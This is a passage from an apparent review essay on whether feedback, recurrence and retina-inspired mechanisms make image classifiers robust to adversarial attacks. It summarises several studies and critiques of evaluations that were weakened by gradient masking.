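The network in *Deep Feedback Models* (Calhas and Oliveira, 2025) sends signals back over a longer distance, from its end to its input. It starts from a nearly blank internal state and processes the picture. It then turns part of the resulting state into extra input channels, which it processes with the picture on the next pass. It makes five passes, and each update has 1/e (about 37%) of the weight of the one before, which keeps the loop stable. If the updates are otherwise equal in size, the first update, which happens before any feedback arrives, has 64% of the total weight.

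Calhas and Oliveira tested networks on shrunken ImageNet pictures with random noise added, not on adversarial attacks. Without noise, the feedback network labelled 41.8% correctly and its feed-forward counterpart 36.3%. At the highest noise level, the figures were 27.8% and 26.0%. The feedback network was more accurate throughout, but its accuracy fell by 14 points, compared with about 10 for the feed-forward network. Feedback improved accuracy, but these results give no reason to expect robustness to an attacker.

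Their tests on medical images include a control network that has the same number of passes and weights as the feedback network, but with its feedback signal set to zero. On eye scans with eight kinds of damage, such as blur and low contrast, the average score was 0.683 for an ordinary network, 0.688 for the control and 0.697 with feedback, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. Feedback therefore improved the score beyond what repeated passes achieved, but only very slightly. Under Gaussian noise, the ordinary network scored higher than both of the others.

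Greco, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2025) isolated feedback differently in *Sensory Robustness through Top-Down Feedback and Neural Stochasticity in Recurrent Vision Models*. They trained small networks that process a picture for ten steps, some with connections from the top layer back to the bottom one and some without. Both kinds had about 1.6 million weights, and they trained several copies of each to average out the effect of the random starting weights.

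Feedback alone made the networks worse at handling random noise. It helped only when the researchers also used dropout, which turns off randomly chosen units (here half) during training. Networks with both feedback and dropout did best under noise and under the stronger attacks. But the researchers attacked the networks only with the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step and is a weak test of a network that loops ten times. The networks without feedback also carried signals from step to step within each layer, so they were recurrent too, and the experiment had no feed-forward network for comparison.

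### More steps and more time

If recurrence protects a network, more recurrent steps should protect it further. *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model* (Garcia-Duran, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tested this on networks that estimate motion instead of classifying images. A small decoder uses the motion estimates to judge whether an approaching object will hit the viewer. The attacker changes the pattern on the object's surface, using gradients through both the network and the program that draws the scene.

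One of the networks, RAFT, estimates motion and refines the estimate by running the same weights again. Its accuracy under PGD was about the same with one round as with six, and substantially higher with twelve. But attacks that didn't use RAFT's gradients worked as well against twelve rounds as against one. If the motion estimate had become more stable, those attacks should have become less effective too. A gradient that becomes harder to follow through twelve rounds would explain the pattern, though the experiment doesn't prove it. When RAFT was retrained on input sampled the way a fly's eye samples it, extra rounds had little or no consistent effect. The experiments didn't compare RAFT with a feed-forward network of the same depth, or with an adversarially trained one.

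Garcia-Duran and colleagues also tested whether copying a brain's wiring makes a network more robust. FlyNet has 45,669 model neurons, and its 1.5 million connections follow a map of the synapses in a fruit fly's visual system. Training adjusts only 734 values. They compared it with two networks that follow the same equations but have freer wiring, one of them with the same number of connections. FlyNet was the least robust of the three under every adversarial attack. The wiring may not be the whole reason, because the other two networks had far more adjustable values (over 11,000 in one and 1.5 million in the other) and the researchers tested only one trained copy of each design. FlyNet is also mostly feed-forward, like the part of the fly's brain it imitates, so its weakness isn't evidence against feedback.

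It may matter more that the attacks on FlyNet exploited the computation behind a known visual illusion. Flies detect motion by comparing the brightness at one point with the brightness at a neighbouring point a moment later. In the reverse-phi illusion, the contrast of a moving pattern flips between frames. This reverses the correlation between the two brightnesses, and flies, monkeys and people all see the pattern move the wrong way. The adversarial surface patterns reversed the same correlation. When the researchers designed a pattern to reverse it, without using the network, FlyNet's estimated probability of a collision fell to about 0.3. Garcia-Duran and colleagues know of no earlier case that ties an adversarial input to an illusion through the same computation. The result supports the view that brains have weaknesses of this kind, but nobody has yet tested these patterns on flies.

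Language models that reason before answering can also spend more time on a picture. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that many kinds of attack succeeded less often when the company's reasoning models used more computation per answer, even without adversarial training. Most of those attacks were in text. The altered pictures came from a collection that other researchers had made to fool different models, so they weren't adapted to the longer reasoning. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* found that extra time helps substantially with attacked pictures only when training has prepared the model, so it's doubtful that extra time alone would protect a model from a white-box attack.

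### Imitating the eye and the early visual cortex

Dapello and colleagues (2020) made feed-forward networks more robust by putting a simulation of the primary visual cortex, the first cortical stage of vision, in front of them, according to *Human Eyes Inspired Recurrent Neural Networks are More Robust Against Adversarial Noises* (Choi, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). The resulting networks are still feed-forward, so if the early stages of vision do protect the brain, engineers could copy that protection without adding feedback.

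#### Several points of view

The eye samples a scene densely at the centre of gaze and sparsely elsewhere. Reddy, Pant and colleagues (2020), in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness*, resampled each picture this way around five fixed points, ran an ordinary network on each version and averaged the scores. In a second design, they imitated the range of scales at which cortical neurons respond. They took four crops of different sizes around each point, shrank them to the size of the smallest and sent each through its own branch of the network.

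This is one of the more careful studies. The attacker's gradient passed through the whole mechanism, and attacks made with a different network did much less damage, which is expected if nothing masks the gradient. The comparison included an ordinary network that also classified five crops of each picture and averaged its answers, so the extra passes alone can't explain the benefit. Resampling the pictures evenly didn't help, which suggests that the uneven spacing matters.

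For changes of up to 0.02 per value, or about 5/255, the two designs improved accuracy by between 0% and 30%, depending on the attack and the data. On ImageNet, the retina-like version also had slightly higher clean accuracy than the five-crop network, 62.9% against 61.3%. The benefit disappeared for larger changes. On CIFAR-10, both designs were less robust than Mądry and colleagues' network and had close to zero accuracy at 0.05, or about 13/255. The mechanism therefore gives limited protection, and it is entirely feed-forward, since the five passes can run in parallel.

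Choi and colleagues combined a similar retina with recurrence. One part of their network processes the whole picture at low resolution and computes where to sample next. Another part samples the picture around that point, and a recurrent layer accumulates the evidence over several glances. The points vary a little at random, so the attacker averaged the gradient over 40 draws at each of 100 PGD steps. The table shows how often attacks with a budget of 0.005, about 1.3/255, succeeded after 12 glances. None of these networks had adversarial training.

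| Network | Clean accuracy | Attack towards a chosen label | Attack towards any wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward, whole picture | 81.8% | 98.4% | 99.3% |
| Recurrent, whole picture | 83.1% | 93.0% | 99.8% |
| Recurrent, one crop per glance | 75.1% | 71.4% | 94.1% |
| Recurrent, two crops per glance | 81.2% | 58.8% | 90.9% |
| Recurrent, retina-like glances | 75.6% | 12.8% | 65.5% |

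The first two rows are the most relevant to feedback. The recurrent network that processed the whole image shifted its attention from step to step, but it was almost as easy to fool as the feed-forward one. Nearly all the improvement came from how the other networks sampled the image. Choi and colleagues explain that when the retina-like network moves its fixation point, the whole layout of its input changes, so a pattern designed for one fixation point fails at the next. Moving a plain crop only shifts the pattern, and convolution responds to a shifted pattern in the same way.

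Even so, attacks towards any wrong label succeeded 79.2% of the time against the retina-like network at a budget of 0.007, less than half the usual ImageNet limit. An adversarially trained feed-forward network was more robust than all of the recurrent ones. The retina-like network recovered further when the researchers gave it 12 more glances than the attacker had planned for. This would help against an attacker who doesn't know how long the network will look, but an attacker who knows could include all 24 glances in the attack.

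#### A filter from the retina

The light-sensitive cells of the retina are linked to their neighbours by gap junctions, direct electrical connections that smooth out noise. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (Yue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a grid of these cells, one for each pixel. Current flows between neighbours in proportion to the difference in their voltages. The simulation runs for 300 milliseconds, and then an ordinary network classifies a picture made of each cell's peak voltage.

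With this filter in front, three standard networks kept 44% to 68% accuracy under PGD attack. When Yue and colleagues also trained them on pictures with random black and white specks, accuracy under attack rose to between 69% and 85%, compared with about 89% on clean pictures. They reported better results than with adversarial training.

Two of the three networks trained with specks were more accurate under PGD than under the one-step attack, for example 83% against 76%. This should have raised doubts, because PGD should lower accuracy more. The gradient it used was probably misleading, and the attacker's gradient had in fact stopped at the filter. Yue and colleagues later rewrote the filter as a 600-step recurrent network and let the gradient pass through it. Both attacks then succeeded, and the benefit disappeared. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that the gap junctions probably mask the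 true gradient.

They suggest that human vision may benefit from the same effect, since the cortex sends no signals back to the retina. I don't think this follows. An attacker's gradient describes how the output changes with the input, and computing it doesn't require the cortex to send signals to the retina. Anyone with an accurate model of the retina could compute it, as Yue and colleagues did.

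### The multi-resolution ensemble

Ensemble Everything Everywhere (2024) made the most ambitious claim for a biologically inspired defence. Its method was inspired by the small, rapid movements of the eye. It makes several copies of each picture at different resolutions, adds noise and small random shifts, and trains a network to classify all the copies together. The paper also reports that an attack on a network's final answer doesn't completely fool its earlier layers. If an attack makes a network label a dog as a car, the middle layers still respond mostly as they do to dogs. The defence therefore combines predictions from several layers, so that an attacker has to fool many layers at the same time.

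The designers reported robustness equal to or better than the best published results, without adversarial training and with a hundredth to a thousandth of the computation. Their reported robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 8/255 was 62% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that the defence's random changes and its way of combining predictions severely masked the gradient. Using standard techniques for attacking such defences, they reduced accuracy to 11% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100. These figures correct their first attempt, in which a programming error allowed changes ten times larger than the budget and made the defence look even weaker.

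Some of the remaining failures may not be real mistakes. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* reports that attacks within 8/255 quite often change what people see too. This could account for part of the drop in accuracy, but the same is true for every network on the benchmark. The 2017 adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, which has no biological mechanism, keeps 44% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the same budget, four times the ensemble's accuracy.
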